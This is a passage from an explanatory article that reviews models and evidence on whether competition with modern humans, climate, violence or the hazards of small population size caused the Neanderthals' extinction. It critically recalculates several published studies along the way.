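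These figures assume that the disadvantage lasted, on average, for the whole period. At 29 years per generation, that is about 24 generations in the fastest case and more than 300 in the slowest. If Neanderthals did better in some climates or regions, those gains would have offset some of their losses. But a population of a few hundred people can die out through bad luck or inbreeding well before the formula brings it close to zero.

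### Models of the Neanderthals' disappearance

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow was among the first to apply such reasoning to the Neanderthals. *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) reports that Zubrow ran a 1989 model more than 300 times, varying the starting populations, their growth rates, the strength of competition and the chance that the two groups would meet. The Neanderthals almost always died out between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact, and only a small set of values let both populations survive for long. He concluded that the Neanderthals disappeared because they were few and had competitors, not because they were badly adapted.

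Zubrow's second model, which Roberts and Bricher date to 2000, included age structure, fertility and mortality. In it, Neanderthals went extinct within 1,000 to 7,500 years if they interacted directly with modern humans and had a death rate about 2 percent higher. The 2 percent is relative, so if 5 in every 100 modern humans died each year, 5.1 in every 100 Neanderthals would. On its own, this disadvantage of 0.1 percent a year fits extinction at the upper end of Zubrow's range. The faster extinctions presumably depended more on the harm he assumed from contact. We would need his equations to confirm this, but Roberts and Bricher note that he didn't reveal those of the first model, and they could only infer what kind he used in the second.

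In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1997), the physicist J. C. Flores modeled Neanderthals and modern humans living on the same supply of food and land. Both populations have the same birth rate, which falls as their combined number rises, and they differ only in mortality. If Neanderthals die at a rate *m* per year, modern humans die at the slightly lower rate *sm*, where *s* is just below 1. The Neanderthals' growth rate is therefore always lower by *m*(1 − *s*) per year, because the shared birth rate cancels out when one growth rate is subtracted from the other. Since the two populations rely on all the same resources, the Neanderthals always die out in this model. They still died out when Flores added steady immigration by modern humans, or let modern humans spread gradually across a landscape.

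In Flores's model, the time to extinction is 1/(*m*(1 − *s*)), where *m* is the Neanderthals' death rate and *s* is modern humans' death rate divided by the Neanderthals'. If extinction took 5,000 to 10,000 years and people lived for 30 to 40 years on average, *s* was between 0.992 and 0.997. Modern humans would have needed a death rate only 0.3 to 0.8 percent lower than the Neanderthals'.

That result is too small, because his extinction time is only the time it takes the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. If the two populations began equal, there would still be more than one Neanderthal for every three modern humans. For the ratio to fall to a thousandth of its starting value in 5,000 to 10,000 years, the gap in death rates must be 6.9 times as large, or about 2 to 5.5 percent. This is still a modest difference, and the low end of the range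 agrees with Zubrow's figure.

Flores also noted that *s* was "curiously close" to a number from toolmaking. A Neanderthal flint knife took about 111 blows in 4 stages, and a modern human one took 251 blows in 9 stages, so the ratio of blows per stage is 0.995. This is surely a coincidence, because blows per stage have no obvious connection with death rates, and the modern human knife took more than twice as many blows in total.

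Zubrow's and Flores's models both fix the advantage from the start. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki instead let it grow. They gave each population a culture level, which could stand for the number or sophistication of its tools. Larger populations produce more innovations, which raise the culture level. A higher culture level raises the carrying capacity, so the population can grow further. A population living alone can therefore settle into one of two stable states, either large with a high culture level or small with a low one. Which state it reaches may depend on accidents of history rather than better brains.

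A small group with a high culture level can then displace a larger one. Suppose that an area supports 20 people at the low culture level and 50 at the high one, and that α and β are both 0.5. Twenty Neanderthals with the low level live there when a few modern humans with the high level arrive. The modern humans can increase because βKN is 10, which is below their carrying capacity of 50. As they approach 50, the Neanderthals die out because αKC is 25, which is above the Neanderthals' carrying capacity of 20.

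A small band of newcomers may lose its skills before it grows large enough to sustain them. Gilpin and his co-authors found that displacement was therefore more likely if populations grew faster than cultures changed. It was also more likely if modern humans were much better learners, or if a higher culture level directly strengthened a population's effect on its rival. In that last case, a growing population gains culture, which makes it a stronger competitor and helps it grow further.

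The 2016 model treated each region as a single well-mixed space. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) added movement across a landscape. It gave the two species identical learning ability, growth and mobility, but started modern humans in the large, high-culture state and Neanderthals in the small, low-culture one. In the simulations, modern humans typically advanced in two waves. The first was sparse and lived on resources that Neanderthals didn't use. Behind it, both species lived at low density, sometimes for a long time, and could have interbred. The second wave was dense and highly skilled, and it replaced the Neanderthals completely if the two species' resource use overlapped enough. With carrying capacities of 20 and 50, the threshold was 20/50, or 0.4. Neanderthals disappeared at an overlap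 of 0.5, but a small number remained among the newcomers at 0.1.

Wakano and colleagues call the second outcome assimilation because the larger population would probably absorb the remaining Neanderthals through interbreeding, although the equations don't include any. But they point out that when overlap is that low, Neanderthals also spread into the modern humans' homeland, and should have contributed to the ancestry of Africans as well as Eurasians. Genetic studies available at the time didn't support this.

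Modern humans' head start didn't guarantee success. If sustaining the higher culture took too many skilled people, the second wave retreated, and both species ended up coexisting at the same low density.

### What the models assume

All these models start with Neanderthals at some disadvantage. Zubrow assumed that contact with modern humans always harmed them, Flores gave them a higher death rate, and Gilpin and colleagues gave them a lower culture level. The calculations show what would follow from such a disadvantage, but they can't show that it existed. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists dispute that modern humans had a higher culture level.

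Wakano and colleagues concede that it "may be special pleading" to start all modern humans in the large, high-culture state and all Neanderthals in the worse one, so they tried weaker assumptions. Replacement could still occur when only the modern humans nearest the border began in the better state. They argue that it could also occur if both species began at the low density, provided that modern humans had enough skilled people at the start. Modern humans still have a head start in both versions, though a smaller one.

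A model can also reproduce the date of the extinction without identifying its cause. Roberts and Bricher built a more general version of the equations in which the supply of prey rises and falls, modern humans keep immigrating, and direct interference between the two groups is separate from competition for food. They ran four simulations, each based on a different hypothesis about the extinction, and in all four the Neanderthals were gone about 5,000 years after modern humans arrived. This is unsurprising, because the model has more than twenty adjustable quantities, many of them poorly known.

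Faria (2000) reached the opposite result from a similar starting point. According to Roberts and Bricher, he tested competition, genocide, disease and interbreeding in a system of three equations and judged none of them sufficient to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. Roberts and Bricher couldn't tell whether the conditions that let both populations survive in his model came from archaeological data or only from how he set up the equations. The same doubt applies to models in which the Neanderthals always die out.

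In other models, Neanderthals go extinct even though modern humans have no competitive advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017) relies on migration and chance, and *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) relies on the hazards of being a small population. But in a larger simulation that combined climate, interbreeding and competition, Neanderthals died out only when modern humans were much better at exploiting food, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*.

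The basic equations also don't distinguish between peaceful and violent competition. The number α can include the effects of someone else killing the reindeer first, occupying a cave, or inflicting a spear wound. Marcus Feldman, who led the 2016 study, told Stanford News in *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that there was presumably "a lot of violence going on at that time", and that a hand axe can be used to destroy as well as to build. Competition could therefore have ended the Neanderthals without war, but a model in which this happens is not evidence that there was no war.

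Such models are more informative when researchers estimate their quantities from data instead of choosing them. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) describes how to fit a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations to archaeological data, with three case studies on the spread of farming. For the Neanderthals, the most useful data would show how far their diet and territory overlapped with those of modern humans, and whether modern humans got more food from the same land.

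## What is the evidence that modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals?

The simplest evidence for competition is timing. After surviving almost 400,000 years of changing climate in Europe, the Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. If they had been equally likely to die out at any time in that span, the chance of extinction in a given 5,000-year period would have been about 1.3 percent.

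Competition isn't the only possible explanation for this striking coincidence. A change in climate could have weakened the Neanderthals and opened Europe to migrants. Or modern humans may have spread because the Neanderthals were already dying out and leaving good land empty. Archaeologists can begin to distinguish these possibilities by working out where and when each group lived.

### How long did the two populations overlap?

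The radiocarbon specialist Thomas Higham led *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), the first large study that used improved methods to date the last Neanderthals across Europe. His team dated around 200 samples of bone, charcoal and shell from 40 sites between Russia and Spain, according to the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans 'overlapped' in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014). They found that the Mousterian, the main stone-tool tradition of the late Neanderthals, ended between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, and estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans had by then overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

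Neanderthals vanished earlier in some regions than in others, so the two groups may often have had little contact. In Time's *Humans and Neanderthals Were Actually Neighbors*, Higham described the two populations as "spatially separated", like the pieces of a mosaic. In the Associated Press' *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix* (2014), the archaeologist Wil Roebroeks cautioned that Higham's study depended heavily on stone tools, which nobody had conclusively linked to particular species. Higham's team counted the overlap from the Uluzzian, an Italian tool tradition that they attributed to modern humans. If Neanderthals made those tools, the overlap was shorter.

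The estimate by Djakovic and colleagues of a 1,400 to 2,900 year overlap covers only France and northern Spain. They compared two tool traditions, the Châtelperronian, which most archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals, and the Protoaurignacian, which most attribute to modern humans. Protoaurignacian tools appeared 2,400 to 2,900 years before the last Châtelperronian ones, and 1,400 to 2,200 years before the last Neanderthals, as estimated from dated bones. The earliest Protoaurignacian sites are in the south of this area, and later ones are further north. Wherever archaeologists have found both traditions at one site, the Protoaurignacian layer is on top.

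Newcomers would leave this pattern whether they replaced the residents or moved into caves that had long been empty. The evidence for who made the tools is also weak. The only human remains from Châtelperronian layers are Neanderthal, but archaeologists dispute whether the bones at the two main sites belong with the tools. The link between the Protoaurignacian and modern humans rests on two baby teeth from Italy.

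Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly met somewhere in Europe, because a modern human from Peștera cu Oase in Romania had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. Geneticists have not yet found any late European Neanderthals with a recent modern human ancestor, but they have sequenced few of their genomes. Djakovic and colleagues suggest that in some regions the first modern humans may never have encountered Neanderthals.

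A find in southern France may mean the first meeting happened much earlier. At Grotte Mandrin, a cave in the Rhône valley, Ludovic Slimak's team found a child's molar that they attribute to a modern human, in a layer between 51,000 and 58,000 years old. Djakovic and colleagues think this claim needs more evidence. Neanderthals later returned to the cave, and archaeologists have found no trace of modern humans anywhere in France for at least the next 12,000 years. If the tooth is a modern human's, the first newcomers failed to establish themselves there and the Neanderthals kept the territory.

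The 45,000-year-old genomes from the cave at Ranis in Germany are firmer evidence that modern humans arrived early. The cave also contained leaf-shaped stone points of a type that many archaeologists had attributed to Neanderthals. Because of a few bones, the whole tool tradition was reassigned to modern humans, which supports Roebroeks's caution about the other traditions.

An overlap of several thousand years is consistent with competition, because a small disadvantage can take that long to eliminate a population. But it shows that contact wasn't quickly fatal, and it leaves time for other causes to act. The timing would support competition more strongly if Neanderthals had vanished first in the regions that modern humans reached first.

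### Did Neanderthals vanish first where modern humans arrived first?

*Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,544 dates and divided Europe into 16 regions by climate, plant growth and animal life. For each region, it estimated when Neanderthal tools disappeared and modern human tools first appeared. The table gives its most likely dates for seven regions, based only on material that people had clearly handled, such as cut-marked bone and charcoal from hearths.

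| Region | Last Neanderthal tools (years ago) | First modern human tools (years ago) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Danube | 39,500 | 45,700 | Overlap of about 6,000 years |
| Western Italy | 39,700 | 44,100 | Overlap of about 4,000 years |
| Upper Danube | 40,000 | 43,300 | Overlap of about 3,000 years |
| Rhône basin | 40,500 | 43,000 | Overlap of about 2,000 years |
| Carpathians | 45,900 | 42,200 | Gap of about 4,000 years |
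| Southern Balkans | 44,900 | 39,300 | Gap of about 6,000 years |
| Britain | 43,400 | 36,200 | Gap of about 7,000 years |

In eastern Europe and Italy, modern humans settled first in the regions where Neanderthals lasted longest. In a quarter of the 16 regions studied, Neanderthal tools ended before any modern human tools appeared. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues therefore doubt that modern humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance there, though they don't rule out competition elsewhere.

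Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to food supply. In the regions where Neanderthals and modern humans did not overlap, plant growth was 27 percent lower on average, and the land could support 41 percent fewer medium-sized herbivores (20 to 300 kilograms). The two populations overlapped for longer where there was more small and medium-sized prey. The researchers suggest that plentiful prey eased the competition and slowed the Neanderthals' exclusion. That may be right, but the correlation would also appear without any competition, because good hunting land would have attracted modern humans early and sustained Neanderthals late.

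Some of the dates are also uncertain. When Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues included material with no clear sign of human handling, the overlap in the Rhône basin grew from about 2,000 years to more than 9,000, and the gap in Britain shrank from about 7,000 years to about 1,000. They estimate that modern humans reached the north of central Europe around 40,000 years ago, but modern humans were living at Ranis some 5,000 years before that. Archaeologists have found leaf-shaped points in Britain similar to those at Ranis, so modern humans may have reached Britain earlier too. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues warn that their dates trace the spread of modern humans after 50,000 years ago and may miss the first arrivals.

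Northern Spain provides a clearer case of Neanderthals disappearing without any sign of modern humans. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* found a gap of 2,700 to 5,800 years between the last Mousterian tools in the Cantabrian region and the first Châtelperronian ones. At the open-air site of Aranbaltza II, archaeologists found Châtelperronian tools that have no technical links with older local tools. *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* concludes that the local Neanderthals died out and that Neanderthals from southern France later took their place.

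If so, Neanderthals sometimes vanished from a region and other Neanderthals eventually resettled it. Modern humans could have turned such local losses into a general extinction by occupying the better land from which the new settlers would have come. This kind of competition would be hard to recognise from dates alone, because Neanderthals would disappear from some regions before any modern humans arrived.

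Evidence from southern Spain has long seemed to fit the competition explanation better. According to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, Neanderthals survived there until about 36,000 years ago because modern humans had not yet settled the area. But Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues date the first modern human tools in Mediterranean Spain to about 42,600 years ago, some 6,000 years before the last Neanderthal tools. If they are right, the Neanderthals who survived longest did so alongside modern humans.

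### Did they depend on the same food?

Researchers can partly reconstruct ancient diets from the chemistry of bones, which helps them judge how far the niches of Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped. The proportion of nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen, rises at each step of the food chain, so a wolf has more of it than the deer it eats. The ratio of heavier to lighter carbon differs between some kinds of plants, and so also between the animals that graze on them. Researchers measure both elements in a human bone and in animal bones from the same area, then calculate which mixtures of prey could have produced the human values.

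*Neanderthals versus Modern Humans* (2011) applied this kind of modelling to both populations and presented the results as evidence that they competed for resources. The study assumed that the two had lived side by side for at least 15,000 years, several times longer than newer dates allow. The method also can't distinguish between prey animals with similar chemistry, and it shows where people got their protein but not whether protein was scarce.

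Animal bones from archaeological sites also suggest a shared diet. In a review of this work, Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues report that Neanderthals and modern humans both ate large and small animals, seafood and plants, and that medium-sized herbivores made up most of their diet. They conclude that the two niches largely overlapped wherever both populations lived. This supports one of the main assumptions of the competition models, but the evidence is not precise enough to calculate whether the niches overlapped enough for one population to exclude the other.

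Some researchers think that modern humans ate a wider range of foods than Neanderthals. The regional comparison gives this idea some indirect support. The date when Neanderthals disappeared was related only to the supply of medium-sized herbivores, whereas the arrival of modern humans was also related to plant growth and small animals. A wider diet would have reduced the overlap between the two groups' diets, but it could still have helped modern humans outcompete Neanderthals. When the herds thinned, modern humans could have lived on rabbits and plants while continuing to hunt the animals that Neanderthals needed. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues say that testing this would require a Europe-wide comparison of the animal bones.

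The two populations may also have hunted the same animals in different places. Most of the sites in the regional study have a break between the Neanderthal and modern human layers. Groups that kept to separate valleys would have met less often, but they could still have competed if the herds moved from one valley to another.

### Were there ten times as many modern humans?

In 2011, the archaeologists Paul Mellars and Jennifer French estimated that the population of south-western France rose about tenfold between the last Neanderthals and the first modern humans there. If that reflected how many people each way of life could support on the same land, a niche overlap of only 0.1 would be enough for modern humans to exclude Neanderthals.

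Mellars and French could not count people, so they instead compared the number of sites, the size of each site and the number of tools at each. Live Science's *Masses of Humans May Have Sent Neanderthals Packing* says they studied settlements between 55,000 and 35,000 years old across about 75,000 square kilometres, and identified the occupants by their tools. All three measures rose two- to threefold. Multiplying these increases together gives a rise of 8 to 27 times, so tenfold is near the bottom of the range.

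Dogandžić and McPherron (2013) disputed the estimate in a published comment, *Demography and the demise of Neandertals*. Each of the measures can rise without population growth. A group that moves camp twice as often leaves twice as many sites. People who return to the same cave year after year spread their rubbish over a larger area, and a new technique can produce more tools from the same number of toolmakers. Younger sites have also had less time to erode. Because the estimate multiplies the three measures, their errors compound. If each measure exaggerated the change by half, an apparent tenfold rise would really have been threefold.

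In 2008, the archaeologist Eugène Morin used other evidence to argue the opposite, that population densities in western Europe fell during the early Upper Palaeolithic, when modern humans replaced the Neanderthals. Comparing averages from before and after the replacement also can't show whether modern humans became numerous while Neanderthals were still there or only after they had gone. A large population would have put pressure on the Neanderthals only in the first case.

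### Could climate explain the Neanderthals' shrinking range?

In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues used a method that ecologists had developed to predict where a species can live. They gave a computer program the locations of dated archaeological sites, simulated temperature and rainfall, and terrain data such as slope. The program searched for rules that distinguished suitable from unsuitable land. For each population in each period, the researchers ran it 1,000 times and combined the ten best results into a map of where people could have lived.

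They compared three periods:

- a mostly mild one from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago
- a severe cold phase from 40,200 to 38,600 years ago
- another mild one from 38,600 to 36,500 years ago

In the first two periods, the maps for Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped broadly, except in southern Spain and Portugal, which suited only Neanderthals. In the third, the modern human range expanded into the south, and the Neanderthal range shrank to parts of the Mediterranean.

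Banks and colleagues tested whether climate had caused the Neanderthals' range to shrink. They identified the conditions in which Neanderthals had lived during a cold phase, then looked for the same conditions in the milder climate that followed. These conditions covered a larger area than before, so Neanderthals should have been able to spread, but they retreated while modern humans advanced. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition with modern humans had driven the Neanderthals out.

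The last step of the argument depends on only five Neanderthal sites. If Neanderthals were still living in the same conditions, the projected map should have predicted where those sites were. The best-performing version of the map marked 56.5 percent of the study area as suitable, and four of the five sites fell in that area. If the sites had been scattered at random, at least four would have fallen there about 28 percent of the time (0.565⁵ + 5 × 0.565⁴ × 0.435). Banks and colleagues give the probability as 0.058, but that is the chance of all five falling there, and even that figure doesn't meet the 0.05 standard they claim. The match is too weak to show that the Neanderthals' needs had stayed the same, and five sites can't establish how far their range extended.

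Newer dates create a further problem, because Higham's team estimates that the Mousterian had ended across Europe before Banks's third period began. The contraction may therefore reflect sites dated too young, or a few disputed late survivors in the south. Even if the climate was good enough, something other than competition, such as the small size of their surviving groups, could have kept Neanderthals from spreading.

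### The volcanic-ash study

The most direct test of whether a natural disaster drove out the Neanderthals faces a similar difficulty. Europe's largest eruption of the past 200,000 years came from a volcano near Naples, at about the start of the severe cold phase. *High-precision 14C and 40Ar/39Ar dating of the Campanian Ignimbrite (Y-5)* (Giaccio, Hajdas and colleagues, 2017) dates it to 39,850 years ago, give or take 140 years. Some researchers had proposed that the eruption and the cold together drove Neanderthals out of much of Europe and left the land to modern humans.

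Lowe, Barton and colleagues, in *Volcanic ash layers illuminate the resilience of Neanderthals and early modern humans* (2012), used the ash to test this. They found ash grains too small to see in the sediments of caves far apart. Because all the grains came from one eruption, anything beneath them in any of the caves is older than the eruption and anything above them is younger. This avoids much of the uncertainty in radiocarbon dates.

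Tools of types associated with modern humans appear below the ash. Lowe and colleagues inferred that most Neanderthals in northern and eastern Europe had disappeared well before the eruption, and that neither the ash nor the cold had a lasting effect on either population. They concluded that modern humans were a greater competitive threat to the Neanderthals than natural disasters were. Sites in southern Italy support this order of events. *From Neandertals to modern humans* (2018) reports that the ash there marks the final stages of the Protoaurignacian. The people who made Protoaurignacian tools had therefore arrived before the eruption.

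The eruption probably changed the climate only briefly. According to *Reconstructing the plinian and co-ignimbrite sources of large volcanic eruptions* (2016), temperatures may have fallen by 6 to 9 °C in eastern Europe and 2 to 4 °C in western Europe, but the cooling would have faded by nearly two-thirds each year. The ash could have left up to 30 percent of Europe's habitable area temporarily unusable. In *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption* (2013), Fitzsimmons, Hambach and colleagues allow for a larger effect, because the eruption and the cold phase may have made each other worse.

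Clive Finlayson of the Gibraltar Museum, a leading advocate of climate as the main cause, replied in Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?* He accepted that the eruption couldn't have killed Neanderthals who were already gone. But he pointed out that tools above and below the ash show only that people were present, not how many there were or whether the later people were survivors or migrants into an empty area, so modern humans could have suffered terribly and left the same evidence.

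Finlayson also objected that Lowe's team had treated competition as the default explanation. In his view, Neanderthals declined over a long period with partial recoveries, and other changes in climate and environment could have caused the decline. He is right that the ash study doesn't test competition. Ruling out the eruption makes the remaining explanations more likely, but it gives no reason to prefer competition over earlier climate change or the risks that small populations face.

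### Is there evidence of killing?

Modern humans could have competed with Neanderthals by attacking them, but archaeologists have found no Neanderthal who was definitely killed by a modern human. The best-known suspected case is Shanidar 3, an older man who lived about 50,000 years ago in what is now Iraq. A sharp object cut one of his left ribs, and the bone had begun to heal before he died.

In 2009, Steven Churchill and colleagues shot and stabbed pig carcasses with stone points to try to identify the weapon that had wounded a Neanderthal. The damage from a light thrown spear matched the wound better than the damage from a heavy thrusting spear. Researchers associate light throwing weapons with modern humans rather than Neanderthals, so the attacker could plausibly have been a modern human. But an accident or a fight with another Neanderthal could also have caused the injury, and there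 is no independent evidence that modern humans were nearby at the time.

A blow with a sharp implement fractured the skull of a young man from Saint-Césaire in France around 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped at that time, but Live Science notes that there is no way to tell which group his attacker belonged to.

In 2009, Fernando Ramirez Rozzi and colleagues reported that a child's jaw with Neanderthal features from Les Rois, also in France, had cut marks like those on butchered reindeer bones at the site. The jaw came from a layer with modern human remains and tools. Modern humans may have eaten a Neanderthal child or removed the teeth for ornaments. But cut marks don't show how someone died, and the child may have been a modern human with some Neanderthal-like features.

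In 2025, researchers re-examined butchered Neanderthal bones from Goyet in Belgium and concluded that the victims were mainly women and children from outside the local area, which suggests conflict between groups. They thought other Neanderthals were more likely to be responsible, but they couldn't rule out modern humans.

The lack of a proven case of modern humans killing a Neanderthal is only weak evidence that such killing was rare. Suppose that modern humans caused 8 percent of late Neanderthal deaths, and that a third of those killings left a mark on bone. A sample of 30 well-preserved skeletons would then contain no visible victim about 44 percent of the time. If 3 in every 100 Neanderthals died of other causes each year, the killings would add about one death a year for every 400 Neanderthals. Killing at that rate could have eliminated the Neanderthals within about 3,000 years, even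 if they had been equal to modern humans in every other way.

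## Could the Neanderthals have disappeared without being outcompeted?

Small populations can die out without any rival, and a large population can replace a small one without being better at anything. One demographic explanation is that the Neanderthals died out because their population was small and isolated, which exposed them to inbreeding, failure to find mates, and chance swings in births and deaths. Other proposed causes are repeated immigration, disease, and absorption, in which a distinct population disappears by interbreeding with a larger one.

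### How few Neanderthals were there?

Geneticists can estimate how strongly chance affected Neanderthal DNA, even though nobody can count the Neanderthals. In every generation, some gene variants become more common and others rarer because some people happen to have more children. This is called genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of having children, that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually smaller than the headcount. If 1,000 women have children but only 100 men father them, the effective size is 4 × 1,000 × 100/1,100, or about 364.

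A single genome is enough for a rough estimate of a population's effective size, *Ne*. Mutations create differences between the two copies of the genome that a person inherits, and genetic drift removes them. In a population of constant size, the share of positions that differ settles at about 4 × *Ne* × *μ*, where *μ* is the mutation rate per position per generation. In the best-preserved Goyet genome, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found differences at about 1.5 of every 10,000 positions. With a mutation rate of 1.25 per 100 million, a common estimate for people, *Ne* is about 3,000. Vaesen and colleagues quote 3,000 to 3,900 from earlier genetic studies, and an estimated headcount of 5,000 to 70,000.

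The evidence for isolation is strongest in the Altai. The parents of one Neanderthal girl there were as closely related as half-siblings. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* reports that in individuals from Chagyrskaya Cave, up to a third of the genome consisted of long stretches in which both copies were identical, which is typical of a small community. But their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, was about ten times as varied as their Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son. The best explanation is that women moved between communities, so even these small groups had some contact with others.

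Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin, may be evidence of isolation further west. Radiocarbon dates suggest that Thorin lived about 50,000 years ago. But Thorin's mitochondrial DNA belongs to one of the older branches that had mostly vanished by then, and Fotiadou and colleagues estimate from its mutations that Thorin lived about twice as long ago. If the radiocarbon dates are right, an old maternal line survived in the Rhône valley long after a newer line had replaced most others in Europe. However, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found the same old line in a tooth from Couvin in Belgium and suggest that it may have been widespread. Mitochondrial DNA traces only one line of ancestors, so it can't show whether Thorin's group kept apart from its neighbours.

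Fotiadou and colleagues also found that the effective size of the Neanderthals' maternal lines fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. Modern humans were at Ranis by then. A decline at that time fits a demographic collapse, but competition would produce the same pattern.

### Did inbreeding wear the Neanderthals down?

In a small population, harmful mutations can become common through genetic drift, or chance. These mutations reduce the number of surviving children, so the population shrinks and drift becomes stronger. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* calls this cycle a "mutational meltdown" and suggests that it may have threatened the Neanderthals. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* cites unusual bones from one Spanish site as support for the idea that inbreeding contributed to their extinction.

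The newer genomes from Belgium count against a meltdown. If harmful mutations had been building up, late Neanderthals should have carried more of them than early ones. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared the two groups on three measures:

- the ratio of mutations that change a protein to mutations that don't
- the predicted damage from changes to proteins
- the number of changes at positions that have stayed the same across many species, which are probably important

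None of the differences was statistically significant. Genetic diversity hadn't fallen either.

With so few good genomes, the tests could easily have missed a modest increase, and two of the three results were fairly close to the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.08 and 0.096). Genetic diversity also falls slowly after a population crash. The fraction lost in each generation is 1/(2*Ne*), where *Ne* is the effective population size, so even if *Ne* had dropped to 500 for 2,500 years, or about 86 generations, diversity would have fallen by only 8 percent. The Goyet genome is therefore good evidence against a long genetic decline, but weak evidence against a sudden collapse at the end.

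Neanderthals could also have carried a heavy but stable burden of harmful mutations. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding left them on average at least 40 percent less fit than modern humans, meaning less successful at leaving descendants. If the two populations had started at equal size, a 40 percent disadvantage in every generation would have left one Neanderthal for every thousand modern humans after about 14 generations, or 400 years. They overlapped for much longer, so the real disadvantage was probably smaller, or they competed only weakly.

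### Can bad luck and low numbers explain the extinction?

Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthals who had no disadvantage except their small numbers. They took birth rates from living hunter-gatherers and death rates from a standard table that matches hunter-gatherers well. Without any further hazards, the simulated populations grew by about 0.8 percent a year. They then started with populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people and simulated every birth, mating and death as a chance event for up to 10,000 years. They ran each version ten times.

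The first test was of inbreeding, whose harm depends on how many mutations people carry that do damage only when a child inherits them from both parents. When these mutations were as common as they are in living people, inbreeding threatened only the test populations that began with 50 members. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of that size, inbreeding would have had to eliminate every band, and it was unlikely to eliminate any given one.

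Next, the researchers tested Allee effects, which slow a population's growth when it is small or thinly spread. People may struggle to find mates, or lack helpers for hunting and childcare. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a year is

0.33 × *N*/(*N* + *A*)

When the strength of the Allee effect, *A*, is zero, women give birth every three years on average. In a population of 1,000, at least one of the ten simulation runs ended in extinction once *A* reached 200, and all ten did once it reached 301. At those values, women give birth every 3.6 years and about every 4 years, respectively. Neither interval is unusual among living hunter-gatherer groups, where the range is 2.3 to 5.4 years.

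Finally, the researchers combined Allee effects with the highest level of inbreeding estimated for modern humans. This made extinction easier in the smallest populations but had almost no effect in populations of 500. They concluded that Allee effects were probably a key factor in the Neanderthals' disappearance and perhaps a sufficient one.

This conclusion depends on a number that nobody has measured. A four-year birth interval is plausible, but the model only works if a small population caused it. In a simpler version of the model, even 70,000 Neanderthals would have died out if Allee effects had lengthened the interval to 3.84 years. It's hard to see why a population that large would have had so much trouble finding mates and helpers, unless it was so spread out that most people rarely met anyone outside their own band. The Belgian genomes suggest that at least some late Neanderthals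 were better connected than that.

The Neanderthals had also been few for hundreds of thousands of years before they disappeared. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a very long time before several misfortunes coincide. It might survive droughts, failed hunts or too many sons in one generation if each happened alone. That is true, but it would mean that modern humans arrived at the critical moment by coincidence.

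They also suggest that groups of modern humans may have settled between groups of Neanderthals, making it harder for the Neanderthals to meet and intermarry. This would have hastened the extinction by exposing the isolated groups to all the dangers of small populations, even if modern humans never took food from them.

### How small a fall in births would have been enough?

In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) started with a much larger population of 35,000 females, or about 70,000 people, in three connected regions of Europe. They chose birth and death rates that kept the population roughly stable, then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, who were having their first children. They counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

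| Fall in young women's fertility | Share of simulations ending in extinction | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | Not given |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,200 years |
| About 5% | 75% | 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,800 years |

Small changes matter because they act over such a long time. A population that shrinks by only 0.02 percent a year will go from 35,000 to 5,000 in 10,000 years. But in the table, nearly half of the simulated populations survived a fall of 2.7 percent, and a quarter died out with no fall. The common summary, that a fall of under 3 percent would have wiped out the Neanderthals, therefore overstates the results.

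In the model, fertility also stays low however few Neanderthals remain. In a real population, a decline would normally leave more food for each survivor, and births would recover. Fertility could stay low for thousands of years if the climate kept getting worse, or if another population ate the food the missing Neanderthals would have eaten. Degioanni and colleagues suggest hunger as a cause, because women with little body fat are less fertile, and they name both climate and competition with modern humans as possible reasons for the hunger. Their model therefore describes how the Neanderthals could have dwindled but not why, so it is compatible with competition.

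### Could modern humans have replaced them by chance?

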